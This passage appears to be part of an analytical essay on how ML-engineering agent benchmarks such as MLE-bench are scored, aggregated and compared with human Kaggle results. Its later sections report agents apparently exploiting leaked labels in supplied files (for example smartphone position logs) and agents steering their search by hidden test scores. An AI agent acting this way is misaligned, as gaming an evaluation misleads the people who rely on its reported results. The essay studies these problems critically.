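An agent can make a large gain more easily when its starting score is low. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, write simple starting scripts for their MLE-bench tasks, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* deliberately uses weak starting solutions. Both choices are fine for comparing agents that share a starting point, but they make the gains look larger than if an experienced engineer had written the first version.

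Differences in starting level can also look like differences between models. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* tested a way of managing an agent's memory called folding, which keeps a short digest of every past attempt. The table gives gold-normalized scores, on which reaching gold is 100:

| Language model | Without folding | With folding | Percent gain | Share of remaining distance to gold |
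|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 | 7.9% | 19% |
| gpt-6-luna | 86.1 | 89.7 | 4.2% | 26% |
| gpt-6-sol | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1.6% | 22% |

The percent gain from folding was five times as large for the weakest model as for the strongest, but folding closed about the same share of the remaining distance to gold for all three.

Deleting unused notes from the agent's library of lessons produced gains of 4.7%, 1.7% and 1.0% for the three models. The researchers suggest that the weakest model gained most because it consults its notes more often. But deletion closed 11%, 11% and 13% of the remaining distance to gold, so the three models may have benefited about equally on MLE-bench. Gold isn't a ceiling, and the paper's second benchmark, which measures the speed of code, has no comparable limit. Still, a reader who saw only the percent gains would probably conclude that these techniques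 are less useful for stronger models.

Gains also leave out cost. DataMaster won medals in 68.18% of contests and DatasetResearch, an agent that searches for datasets for another agent to use, in 59.09%, a difference of two contests out of 22. Per contest, DataMaster cost $1.61 and took 12 hours, while DatasetResearch cost $0.15 and took 72 minutes. The extra medals may be worth about ten times the time and money, but readers can't judge that from the gain alone.

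Liu and colleagues plot gain against cost. ML-Agent achieved an average gain of more than 15% on new tasks for less than one cent per run, whereas some agents using GPT-5 cost over 20 times as much. Preparing and training the model cost another $322.81. The researchers estimate that a user would need between 1,518 and 4,262 runs to recover that sum, depending on which agent they would otherwise have chosen.

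### The spread of the field and the last step

A ratio to a top human score leaves out how close together the other human scores are. In the toxic comments contest, the median AUC divided by the gold threshold is 0.9808/0.9874 = 0.993. In the pizza contest, it is 0.5996/0.9791 = 0.61. An agent with a ratio of 0.90 would be well below the median in the first contest but earn a silver medal in the second.

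Measuring from the median removes this problem, but the same share of the distance to gold can still represent very different achievements. In the pizza contest, the score halfway from the median to gold is an AUC of 0.789, which is enough for silver. In the toxic comments contest, the halfway score is 0.9841, which falls short of bronze because bronze lies 85% of the way to gold.

Like percentiles, these formulas give equal steps equal credit, although the first tenth of the gap may require only a standard model and the last may require an idea that few entrants had. This difference in difficulty varies between contests, and the share of the gap closed doesn't measure it.

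### When the measures disagree about the winner

In FML-bench, two measures rank the same agents differently. AIDE had a higher mean improvement (0.178) than OpenEvolve (0.151), an agent that evolves a population of programs. But OpenEvolve won 52.8% of its head-to-head comparisons with other agents, while AIDE won 49.4%. Zou and colleagues count a win whenever one agent's raw score is better than another's, by any margin.

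AIDE's lead in mean improvement comes from a single task on protecting the privacy of training data, where it scored 0.530 and OpenEvolve scored 0.032. Without that task, the averages are 0.157 and 0.158.

The next table shows invented results for two agents, A and B, that start from the same scripts in three contests. A lower log loss is better, so the ratio for that metric is the best human score divided by the agent's. Each pair lists A's result first.

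| | Contest 1 (AUC) | Contest 2 (log loss) | Contest 3 (accuracy) | Average | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | 0.970 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Median human | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.80 | | |
| Gold threshold | 0.990 | 0.30 | 0.90 | | |
| Best human | 0.995 | 0.25 | 0.95 | | |
| Final scores | 0.990, 0.975 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.85, 0.80 | | |
| Percent gain | 2.1%, 0.5% | 10%, 40% | 21.4%, 14.3% | 11.2%, 18.3% | B |
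| Share of median-to-gold distance | 200%, 50% | 30%, 120% | 150%, 100% | 127%, 90% | A |
| Ratio to best human | 0.995, 0.980 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.84 | B |
| Share of baseline-to-best gap | 80%, 20% | 17%, 69% | 60%, 40% | 52%, 43% | A |
| Overcome rate | 20%, 80% | 10%, 60% | 30%, 70% | 20%, 70% | B |

A scores better in contests 1 and 3, and B scores better in contest 2. The first four measures all show this, but they produce different overall winners because they weight the size of each win differently. Percent gain and the plain ratio make B's lead in log loss look large and A's lead in AUC look tiny.

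Each measure suits a different question:

- Percent gain is for asking how much an agent changed a score relative to its starting value. It works best within one contest whose metric has a meaningful zero, such as an error in dollars.
- The share of the median-to-gold distance is for asking how large an improvement is compared with the difference between an ordinary entry and a gold-level one.
- The ratio to the best human is for asking how the final scores compare in size, and it needs a sensible zero.
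- The share of the baseline-to-best gap is for asking how much of the improvement that people are known to have achieved the agent also achieved.
- The overcome rate is for asking how often another attempt is worth making. B's attempts usually help, while A's rarely do, so A is the riskier choice for somebody who can afford only a few.

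## Combining many competitions into one number

A benchmark's main score is usually an average over many competitions, each with several runs. Before calculating it, researchers must decide what score to give a failed attempt, whether to limit extreme scores, how to average the runs and competitions, and which competitions to include. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the gap between two leading agents.

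### What an invalid submission scores

MLE-bench's medal rate counts an attempt without a valid file the same as a valid attempt that misses bronze. Ko and colleagues use percentiles and give an invalid file 0, which places it below every human entry. On a distance-based scale, the meaning of 0 depends on the anchors.

The next table uses the invented log-loss contest again, where the worst human scored 34.5 and the best 0.25. The last column applies a floor that raises every negative score to 0.

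| Submission | Worst–best score | Median–gold score | Median–gold score with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold threshold (0.30) | 0.9985 | 1 | 1 |
| Median human (0.50) | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent (0.60) | 0.990 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every case (0.693) | 0.987 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Invalid file, scored as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the worst–best scale, scoring an invalid file as zero ranks it equal to the worst human. On the median–gold scale with a floor at zero, it ranks the file equal to the median human, so an agent that crashes ties with every agent whose valid predictions fall below the median. Without the floor, a zero for invalid files creates a perverse incentive, because an agent scoring −0.5 could raise its score by deleting its file.

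The choice of scale can reverse which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A gets a log loss of 0.60 in ten such contests, while agent B reaches the gold threshold in five and crashes in the other five. A averages 0.990 and B averages 0.499 on the worst–best scale, but on the median–gold scale with a floor, A averages 0 and B averages 0.5.

Invalid files had a large effect on the first MLE-bench results. With AIDE, o1-preview produced a valid file in 82.8% of attempts and GPT-4o in 54.9%. o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and GPT-4o in 8.7%, a ratio of 1.9. Among valid files only, the rates were 20.4% and 15.8%, a ratio of 1.3. The second ratio is also an imperfect measure of quality, because GPT-4o may have produced its valid files mainly in the easier competitions.

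Later agents produce fewer invalid submissions. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports valid submissions in 96.89% of tasks. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five small language models (8 to 12 billion parameters) each produced valid files in at least 90.9% of the Lite competitions, though none won more than three medals. For agents like these, the score assigned to an invalid file matters much less than it did in 2024.

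A failure isn't always the agent's fault. In one of Ko and colleagues' failed runs, on the toxic comments contest, the server that checks submissions returned an internal error.

Researchers also need a rule for attempts that have no result. *Praxist* keeps them in the denominator and counts them as no medal. MLE-bench's public leaderboard similarly counts competitions missing from an incomplete seed as failures. Counting missing results this way stops a developer from raising the medal rate by leaving out competitions that went badly, but it makes the rate hard to interpret.

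The agent Leeroo is one of those with padded seeds. *MARS* (2026) reproduces Leeroo's results for the 15 high-complexity competitions, where its rates of valid submissions, above-median scores and medals are all 40.0%. That is six competitions out of 15 in each seed, and every valid submission won a medal. An agent that wins a medal with every valid submission is unlikely to produce nine invalid ones out of 15, so some of the nine may have no run. If so, 40.0% is a lower bound on Leeroo's medal rate, and its valid-submission rate doesn't measure reliability.

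### Clipping

Clipping can cap scores at the top as well as set a floor at the bottom. The main argument for a cap is that it stops one competition from dominating the average. In the insults contest, the median AUC is 0.7784 and the gold threshold is 0.8332, so DataMaster's AUC of 0.956 gets a median–gold score of 3.2. That adds about as much to the average as just reaching gold in three other contests. A cap of 1 would lower the score to 1, the same as for just reaching gold.

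In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) propose capping each task's score at 3, so that no task can contribute more than 3/n to an average over n tasks. Their example is from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making code faster, where each score is the logarithm of the agent's speedup divided by the logarithm of an expert's. In one task, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, so an agent that made the code 1.1 times as fast would score ln 1.1/ln 1.001, or about 95. Without a cap, this task would account for a third of the total score.

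The cap's exact value is a convention. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the cap affected only 4% of runs, and setting it to 2 or removing it did not change how finely the score separated the top agents. Dong and colleagues say that if many runs hit the cap, the reference is probably too weak and the benchmark needs a better one.

Clipping discards information at both ends. In the insults contest, every AUC above about 0.943 scores 3 and every AUC below 0.7784 scores 0, including that of an agent that guesses at random.

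### Medals against graded scores

A graded score, which gives partial credit, retains more information than a medal, so it might be expected to separate agents better. Dong and colleagues tested this by rescoring published runs. For MLE-bench they had 27 agents and 74 tasks, and 10.8% of the runs beat the gold threshold. They scored the runs in three ways:

- by medals, as a pass or a fail
- by a capped score, with partial credit up to gold and none beyond it
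- by a linear score with the median human at 0 and the gold threshold at 1, a floor at 0 and a cap at 3

Invalid runs got 0.

The top ten agents were then grouped into tiers, with more tiers meaning a finer ranking. The top agent leads the first tier, and the agents ranked below it join that tier until one scores significantly lower than the leader. That agent leads the second tier, and so on. The significance test covers all pairs of agents at once and keeps the chance of even one false split at about 5%.

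Their second measure is a saturation index, which compares the first agent with the fifth:

S = exp(−R²), where R = n^(1/4) × (mean gap)/(standard deviation of the gaps)

Here n is the number of tasks, and each gap is the first agent's score on a task minus the fifth's. If the first agent leads by a similar amount on most tasks, R is large and S is close to 0. If its lead is small compared with how much the gaps vary, S is close to 1 and the differences among the top five are indistinguishable from noise.

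The table gives the results for MLE-bench and ALE-Bench. The reference is the gold threshold on MLE-bench and the median human on ALE-Bench.

| Score | MLE-bench tiers | MLE-bench S | ALE-Bench tiers | ALE-Bench S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partial credit up to the reference | 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Credit above the reference, up to 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.03 |

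On MLE-bench, medals separated the leaders best. Their index of 0.10 across 74 tasks means that the mean gap between first and fifth place was about 0.52 standard deviations. That is 2.7 times the gap of about 0.19 implied by an index of 0.73.

ALE-Bench shows the opposite because its pass mark, the median human, had become too easy. Of all runs, 47.8% beat it, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Pass-or-fail scoring could no longer distinguish the best models, though they still differed in how far they exceeded the median. Partial credit below the median didn't help. When Dong and colleagues kept the pass-or-fail rule below the median and added credit only above it, the scores again separated all three tiers.

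On MLE-bench, few runs exceeded gold and the medals already distinguished the agents, so there was less to recover. Dong and colleagues attribute the blurring to the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics, in which a few competitions produce very large scores. These scores increase the variation in the gaps more than they increase the average gap.

The heavy tail above gold can't fully explain this, though, because S had already risen to 0.52 with scores capped at the gold threshold. Part of the reason may be that medals exaggerate small, consistent leads. If one agent regularly finishes just above bronze and another just below, medals turn each small gap into a full point. That would make the ranking finer but not more correct. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues checked their scores against the contests' own human rating system, and the capped score agreed with it well.

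Medals may also lose their advantage as agents improve. If the leading agents start winning medals in nearly every competition, MLE-bench will be in the same position as ALE-Bench is now, and giving credit for performance above the gold threshold will become more useful.

Dong and colleagues therefore still recommend a graded score for new benchmarks. They use logarithms for quantities with a natural zero, such as running time, and for Kaggle metrics they use the linear score with the same floor and cap. They would exclude tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline, and report the share of valid runs and the cost separately.

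They also propose dated anchors, which are baseline and reference results that a benchmark's designers would fix, date, and keep for later versions so that old and new scores share a scale. They tested this by treating half of ALE-Bench as an old version and a harder half as a new one. Rerunning three reference agents linked the two halves nearly as accurately as rerunning every old model, within 1 to 3 points. MLE-bench's fixed 2024 leaderboards already provide half of this. The planned second version could keep those anchors, but repairing a competition may change its difficulty, so some agents would still need to run again.

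### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Most benchmarks take a plain mean over competitions. Tang and colleagues also report the median and the interquartile mean for the 12 MLGym tasks. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They give only raw scores for their 10 MLE-bench tasks.

Their published results give MELD these 12 scores, from lowest to highest:

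0.44, 0.57, 0.60, 0.66, 0.67, 0.74, 0.76, 0.79, 0.86, 0.91, 0.93, 1.00

MELD's mean score is 0.745. Its median, halfway between the sixth and seventh scores, is 0.753. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest three and highest three scores and averages the other six, is 0.748. The three figures are close because no score is extreme. MELD leads its strongest rival, ARTS*, on all three measures, where ARTS* has 0.694, 0.669 and 0.684 respectively.

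The agreement depends on the cap. Without it, MELD's Titanic score would be 3.2 instead of 1.00, which would raise the mean to 0.93 but leave the median and interquartile mean unchanged. Researchers who report the median or interquartile mean therefore need a cap less.

The same resistance to extremes can hide failures. If MELD had produced nothing valid on its weakest task, its 0.44 would become 0 and the mean would fall to 0.709, but the other two figures would not change.

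Tang and colleagues list a fourth measure, the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from 1. When no score exceeds 1, the gap equals one minus the mean. MELD's gap is 0.255 and its mean is 0.745, so the gap adds no evidence here.

Medians and interquartile means suit graded scores better than medals. Suppose an agent wins medals in 70 of 100 competitions, so its results are 70 ones and 30 zeros. The median is 1. The interquartile mean drops 25 zeros and 25 ones, leaving 45 ones and 5 zeros, which average 0.90. Both numbers overstate the agent's 70% medal rate.

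Other averages give failures more weight. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so a few very low scores pull it down sharply. By Dong and colleagues' test, that score put all seven models in one tier, while counting how often each model matched the expert separated them into four tiers.

### Seeds and the reported error

Researchers normally calculate the medal rate for each seed and then average across seeds. Averaging by competition first gives the same result if every seed covers every competition, but otherwise the results can differ. For example, an agent that wins a medal in all three runs of one competition and fails in its only run of another has a medal rate of 75% over attempts but 50% over competitions.

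The figure after the ± sign is usually the standard error over seeds:

standard error = (standard deviation of the seeds' medal rates)/√(number of seeds)

*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal rate of 70.22 ± 1.18% from three runs of all 75 competitions. Runs with 51, 53 and 54 medals would produce these figures. Their rates are 68.0%, 70.7% and 72.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.04 points and a standard error of 2.04/√3 = 1.18 points.

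This error shows how much the result would vary if the same agent attempted the same competitions again. It leaves out the choice of competitions. If the 75 competitions were a random sample from a larger pool, and the agent's result in each were always the same, the standard error from that choice would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/75) = 0.053

or about 5 percentage points, more than four times the reported figure. MLE-bench's competitions are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to how well the result would carry over to others.

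The contrast is greater on small sets of competitions. *MARS* lists a medal rate of 33.3 ± 0.0% for Famou-Agent on the 15 high-complexity competitions. The zero means the agent won five medals in each of three seeds. By the same formula, the error from the choice of competitions is about 12 points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, uses the bootstrap to compare the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks with the uncertainty due to variation between runs. The bootstrap draws results at random from those observed, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. Doing this thousands of times produces a range of averages, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Drawing new sets of tasks gave a much wider spread than drawing only new runs of the same tasks, because performance varied so much from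 task to task.

On MLE-bench Lite, a medal in one competition adds 100/22 = 4.5 percentage points to the medal rate for a single seed, or 1.5 points to the average over three seeds if the agent earns it in only one. *Diversity over Scale* reports a medal rate of 18.2% (four medals) for an ensemble of five small models, compared with 13.6% (three medals) for the best single model. The share of competitions in which each scored above the median is better evidence for the ensemble, at nine of 22 compared with five.

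When two agents attempt the same competitions, it is best to compare their scores on each competition. A hard competition lowers both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Dong and colleagues use such paired comparisons for their tiers.

### More attempts

Developers can also let an agent try each competition several times and count a success if any attempt wins a medal. Researchers call the resulting success rate pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, so the ordinary medal rate is pass@1.

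With n runs of a competition, of which c won a medal, Chan and colleagues estimate the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one medal:

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain no medal-winning run. Suppose an agent wins a medal in one of its 16 runs of a competition. Half of all selections of eight runs include that run, so the competition contributes 50% to pass@8 but 6.25% to pass@1.

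In the 2024 experiments, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one, so extra attempts could make up for the difference between two generations of model.

The increase was still much smaller than it would have been if o1-preview had the same chance of a medal in every competition. With a 16.9% chance in each, eight independent attempts would earn a medal in 1 − 0.831⁸, or 77%, of competitions on average. The actual rate was 34.1%, which suggests that o1-preview's chances were concentrated in a minority of competitions and that eight attempts were not enough in most of the others.

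Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the winning attempt. In MLE-bench, the grader does this by scoring the attempts against the hidden test answers. An agent without those answers would have to choose by validation score and would sometimes choose wrongly, so its medal rate with eight attempts and one final submission would probably be below 34.1%.

A result that takes the best of several runs is close to pass@k, and papers need to label it clearly. *ScienceFlow* won a medal in at least one run in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%, but reports the 70.22% average across runs as its headline result. The difference is small because its runs mostly succeeded in the same competitions.

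*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports only the best medal its developers recorded for each Lite competition, and warns that this is not an estimate of pass@1. The developers saw the grades between versions and used them to guide their work. The paper lists three confirmations for each competition, but some of these are regrades of the same prediction file, so they don't show that the agent could repeat the result.

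### More time

Chan and colleagues also raised the limit on programs tenfold, to 5,000, in the 100-hour experiment with GPT-4o in AIDE. The medal rate rose from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100 hours. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly.

Restarting AIDE may have been a better use of time than letting it continue. Six separate 24-hour attempts, 144 hours in total, gave 17.0%, compared with 11.8% for one 100-hour run. The comparison is biased towards separate attempts, because the grader picks the best of the six, while AIDE has to choose its own final submission in the single run. Still, a benefit from restarting would fit with how AIDE works, since a long run keeps building on the same early programs.

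Newer agents seem to benefit more from long runs. Counting the best of its runs, *ScienceFlow* had a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 76.0% (57 medals) with 48 hours per competition, twice MLE-bench's standard time. That is 5.3 points, or four competitions, above the agent AIBuildAI-2, but the extra time could account for some of the lead, and AIBuildAI-2's figure comes from its own developers' settings.

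### Which competitions count

The average depends heavily on the mix of difficulty levels. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use 30 competitions that OpenAI had chosen for its GPT-5 system card (a report published with the model), and only five of them are of low complexity. If o1-preview's medal rate at each level stayed the same on this selection, the model would score about 13%, compared with 16.9% on the full benchmark and 34.3% on Lite.

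Some researchers choose only tasks that an agent can sometimes do. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains a small model by rewarding good solutions, so it needs tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. It keeps 12 tasks for which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries. This selection is reasonable for studying training, but the average over those tasks is weak evidence of performance on the rest of MLE-bench.

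Ko and colleagues follow the same rule in choosing 17 of the 22 Lite competitions. They left out four image competitions in which only 2.3% to 11.6% of their agents' programs ran cleanly and produced a submission, compared with 38.6% in the 17 they kept. They also left out a competition on whale calls, for which they had no program runs.

The selection raises the scores of every method in the paper. In the main 12-hour runs, base AIDE had a mean percentile of 45.4, and the best new method without skipped runs, UCB, had 52.1. If both had scored 0 in the five missing competitions, their averages over all 22 would be 35.1 and 40.3, and UCB's lead would shrink from 6.7 points to 5.2. That is the worst case, and the agents would probably have produced some valid files. UCB's 52.1 still isn't comparable with another agent's average over the full Lite set.

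DataMaster also reports normalized gains over 17 Lite competitions, but shares only 15 of them with Ko and colleagues. The other two in DataMaster involve diabetic eye disease and whale calls, while Ko and colleagues' other two involve toxic comments and taxi fares.

The word "lite" can be misleading too. *AutoMind* (2025) excludes tasks for which the previous best agent made no valid submission, then samples one or two from each category. It calls these 15 tasks a lite version of MLE-bench, but they include medium- and high-complexity competitions. Its "easy" group includes two competitions, on vaccine degradation and volcanic eruptions, that Chan and colleagues rated high-complexity.

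*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* creates harder sets of 14 and 10 tasks by keeping only those that a weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, failed and a stronger one, Kimi K3, solved. These tasks are useful for testing whether a change to the scaffold helps, because scores on them have room to change. But they exaggerate the difference between the two models used to select them.

*EurekAgent* illustrates how little one can conclude from a small selection of competitions. It grouped the 22 Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled two easy ones, two medium and three hard. Earlier agents' medal rates in these seven ranged from 57.0% for detecting cancer in tissue images to 0.4% for identifying dog breeds and for one of the Tabular Playground contests. This is a sensible way to get a varied sample, and the comparison was generous to rival agents in using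 the upper end of their reported ranges.

EurekAgent ran once on each of the seven competitions and won six medals, while the five rivals in the comparison each had a medal rate equivalent to five out of seven. An agent with a 5/7 chance of a medal in every competition would win six or more medals about 36% of the time.

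## Whether agents and the human entrants are comparable

Medals, percentiles and distance-based scores treat an agent's result as if it were an entry on the human leaderboard. But the agent and the humans had different tools and deadlines, they usually predicted different test rows, and the agent's language model may have been trained on the winners' solutions. Some of these differences raise the agent's score and others lower it, by amounts that vary between competitions.

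### Different test rows

In 71 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, agents are scored on rows from Kaggle's training set, while the humans were scored on Kaggle's original test rows. Chan and colleagues expect the two sets of scores to be comparable, "especially on average", because example submissions and gold-level submissions gave consistent results. Scores in single competitions could still shift substantially even if the averages are similar.

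The Tabular Playground contest of December 2021 probably has such a shift. Its 1,189 human teams had nearly equal scores, and Kulibaba and colleagues list the thresholds as 0.95658 for bronze and 0.95660 for gold. DataMaster's first solution scored 0.96330 on MLE-bench's version, beating the gold threshold by 0.0067, more than 300 times the gap between bronze and gold. The new test set has about 400,000 rows, so luck would explain a difference of a few ten-thousandths at most.

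Easier test rows are a more likely explanation for DataMaster's result than a discovery that every leading team missed. When Kulibaba and colleagues uploaded five other agents' predictions for this contest to Kaggle, none of the agents beat more than 29% of the human teams on average. An easier test set can therefore give a below-median agent a gold medal. Medals and percentiles are very sensitive to the difficulty of the test set because many teams' scores are close together. If scores were rescaled so that 0.5 became 0 and the gold threshold became 1, DataMaster's first solution would get 1.015, barely more than a gold-level entry.

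Other changes to the data make the task harder. The chemistry contest lacks the coordinates of the test molecules. In the whale-call contest, Kaggle gave entrants four days of labelled recordings. MLE-bench uses two of those days as the test set, so the agent has half as much training data as the humans had. In the speech-recognition contest, the test set includes kinds of label that don't belong there, which presumably lowers scores, but the same speakers appear in the training and test data, which presumably raises them.

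Even if the old and new rows were equally hard on average, using separate rows would add noise. Suppose an agent and a human each have a model with a true accuracy of 90%, and on 4% of rows only one of the two models is right. If both predict the same 1,000 rows, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.04/1,000) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

If each predicts a separate set of 1,000 rows, it is

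√(2 × 0.90 × 0.10/1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The error doubles because an unusually hard set of rows no longer lowers both scores together.

Small test sets make scores noisier. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* lists 64 test recordings for the bird contest, where Kaggle had 323, so chance deviations are about √(323/64) = 2.2 times as large. Noise tends to raise a weak agent's medal rate, because a lucky test set can add a medal and the agent has few medals to lose to an unlucky one. Noise lowers the rate for an agent that usually finishes above the bronze threshold.

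### Sending predictions to Kaggle

Kulibaba and colleagues tested the comparison directly by running six combinations of agent and language model, once each, on the 15 MLE-bench Lite competitions in Kompete-bench. They then compared the medals earned on MLE-bench with those earned by submitting to Kaggle. The numbers in brackets are the counts out of 15 that match the published percentages.

| Agent and model | Medals on MLE-bench | Medals on Kaggle | Medals on both |
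|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 20% (3) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 27% (4) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% (2) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% (2) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 27% (4) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (3) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |

All six won fewer medals on Kaggle, and the total fell from 18 to nine. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates.

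The last column shows that only three of the nine Kaggle medals have a matching medal on MLE-bench. If the only difference were that MLE-bench's test rows are easier, nearly all nine should have one. Much of the disagreement must therefore be noise, from the choice of rows or, if the two sets of predictions came from different runs, from variation between the agents' runs.

The sample is also small. Across the six combinations, 15 medals appeared only on MLE-bench and six only on Kaggle. If the two kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the combinations attempted the same competitions, so an easy test set would have helped all of them.

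KompeteAI, the paper's own agent, is missing from the table, but its other results also suggest that it wins fewer medals on Kaggle than on MLE-bench. It won medals in 51.5% of MLE-bench Lite, or about 11.3 of the 22 competitions. Fifteen of those competitions are also in Kompete-bench, and even if KompeteAI won medals in all seven of the others, it must have averaged at least 4.3 medals in these 15. On Kaggle, its average result over three runs reached the bronze threshold in only one of the 15, the dogs and cats contest, where it beat 91% of teams. A single run can earn a medal even when the average falls below the threshold, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

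MLE-bench probably overstated how well these agents did on these competitions, but it is much less certain that it doubled their medal rates. The experiment covers only small datasets and agents from 2025.

Submitting to Kaggle, as Tan and colleagues did with AGENTGA, removes the problem of different rows altogether.

### Answers in the supplied files

Cutting a test set out of the training data can leave answers behind, because Kaggle often supplies extra files for training examples. MLE-bench's maintainers list four competitions in which the agent can read off the answers, or nearly so:

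- **Requests for free pizza.** One field names the person who gave the pizza, if known. The agent has to predict whether the request succeeded, and a named giver means that it did.
- **Smartphone positions.** The test folders include position logs called span_log.nmea, which make a perfect error of 0 easy to achieve.
- **Kidney images.** A data file accompanies each test image and makes a nearly perfect score trivial.
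- **Gesture recognition.** The file for each test recording lists the gestures with their first and last frames. Sorting them by first frame gives the full answer.

The GitHub user EdanToledo, in *[Issue] Google Smartphone Decimeter Challenge 2022*, reported the smartphone leak after an agent apparently found it. Kaggle's own test data doesn't include the logs, so the human entrants couldn't use the leak. An agent that used it would rank far above all of them.

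An agent that exploited all four leaks would raise its medal rate by 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points, if it would otherwise have won no medals in those contests. Lite includes only one of the four, the pizza contest, so the rate there could rise by at most 4.5 points. Distance-based scores without a cap could rise more, because a perfect score can be far better than the best human result.

Agents don't always find these answers. DataMaster's best AUC in the pizza contest was 0.650, although the leaked field should allow nearly 1. Some humans may have found a leak there, since better modelling alone can't easily explain the jump from the silver threshold of 0.765 to the gold threshold of 0.979, which was set by tenth place.

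The maintainers postponed the repairs to keep results comparable, and they ask developers to include the faulty competitions in their overall scores. For submissions after 24 April 2025, the public leaderboard has a "Known Leakage" mark, which depends on developers reporting that their agent used leaked labels, but a developer who hasn't read the agent's code may not know that it did.

Screening for cheating after the run helps. *Praxist* reports accepted scores for a baseline using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 70 of the 75 competitions and leaves the other five unscored after a check for severe cheating. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no real violations among medal-winning submissions. The two checks differ, so they don't establish a trend, but the 2024 result is weak evidence about newer agents.

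Answers can also reach the agent from outside the supplied files. *CoMind* (2025), which describes an agent that competes on Kaggle, warns that MLE-bench's test rows may already be in public datasets or in the training data of public models. Kaggle published those rows with their labels as training data, so any model trained on the full set was trained on the test answers. An agent that downloads such a model could get an inflated score without the agent or its developer noticing.

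### Agents that see their test scores

Some developers let their agents see test scores during the run. A dispute over this practice began in February 2026, when Baidu's LoongFlow team submitted its results in hundredwz (2026), *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. LoongFlow evolves programs over many rounds. Another developer objected that it chose which programs to develop further using their scores on the hidden test answers. Kaggle's entrants never saw their scores on the rows that decided the final ranking.

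The advantage is largest when the test set is small. Among 100 models that are each 90% accurate, the best scores about 91% by luck on 3,000 rows, but about 94% on the 321 rows of the iceberg contest. A search guided by test scores can also make real improvements faster, because it doesn't spend time on changes that only help on the validation data.

Some developers replied that the greater problem was private code, because nobody can check an agent without seeing its code. A maintainer accepted the submission and pointed out that the leaderboard already showed whether source code was available. The maintainers later moved LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, to a separate table. This treats open and secretive teams unequally, because a team that publishes nothing is unlikely to have its entry moved. By one developer's count in 2026, only 15 of the 28 entries on the main table had complete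 public code.

The maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026. A May submission, warlockee's (2026) *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, includes a new disclosure statement in which developers confirm that the agent received no signals from the hidden test set during its runs.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* describes a related concern that contributed to the pause. Many agents now use a library of lessons from earlier competitions, and some of these lessons come from winning solutions to the same tasks the agents are tested on. Some developers exclude the target competition by name, but this misses later editions in the same series. MLE-bench includes three Herbarium contests on identifying plants, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, so an agent could attempt the 2020 contest with lessons from the 2022 one. An agent that adds to its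 library during the benchmark can also use lessons from one test competition in the next.

### Contamination

The model may also have learned about a competition during pretraining. Most MLE-bench competitions have been public for years, along with their forum posts and winning code. Agents must train a predictive model, which prevents them from submitting memorized labels, but they can still use a memorized winning approach.

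Chan and colleagues ran two tests on GPT-4o. For the first, they measured the model's familiarity with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which often describe winning solutions. For a document of n tokens (words or pieces of words), familiarity is the average probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it:

familiarity = [p(t₁) + p(t₂ | t₁) + … + p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]/n

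A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has seen in training, so these probabilities can be used to estimate how familiar it is with a text. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its performance in that competition.

This test could easily miss a real effect. The model also assigns high probabilities to plain, predictable writing that wasn't in its training data. Famous competitions may be both more familiar to the model and harder, and the two effects could offset each other. Performance was also measured on a scale from the sample submission's score to the gold-medal score, and the sample submission's score varies almost arbitrarily between competitions.

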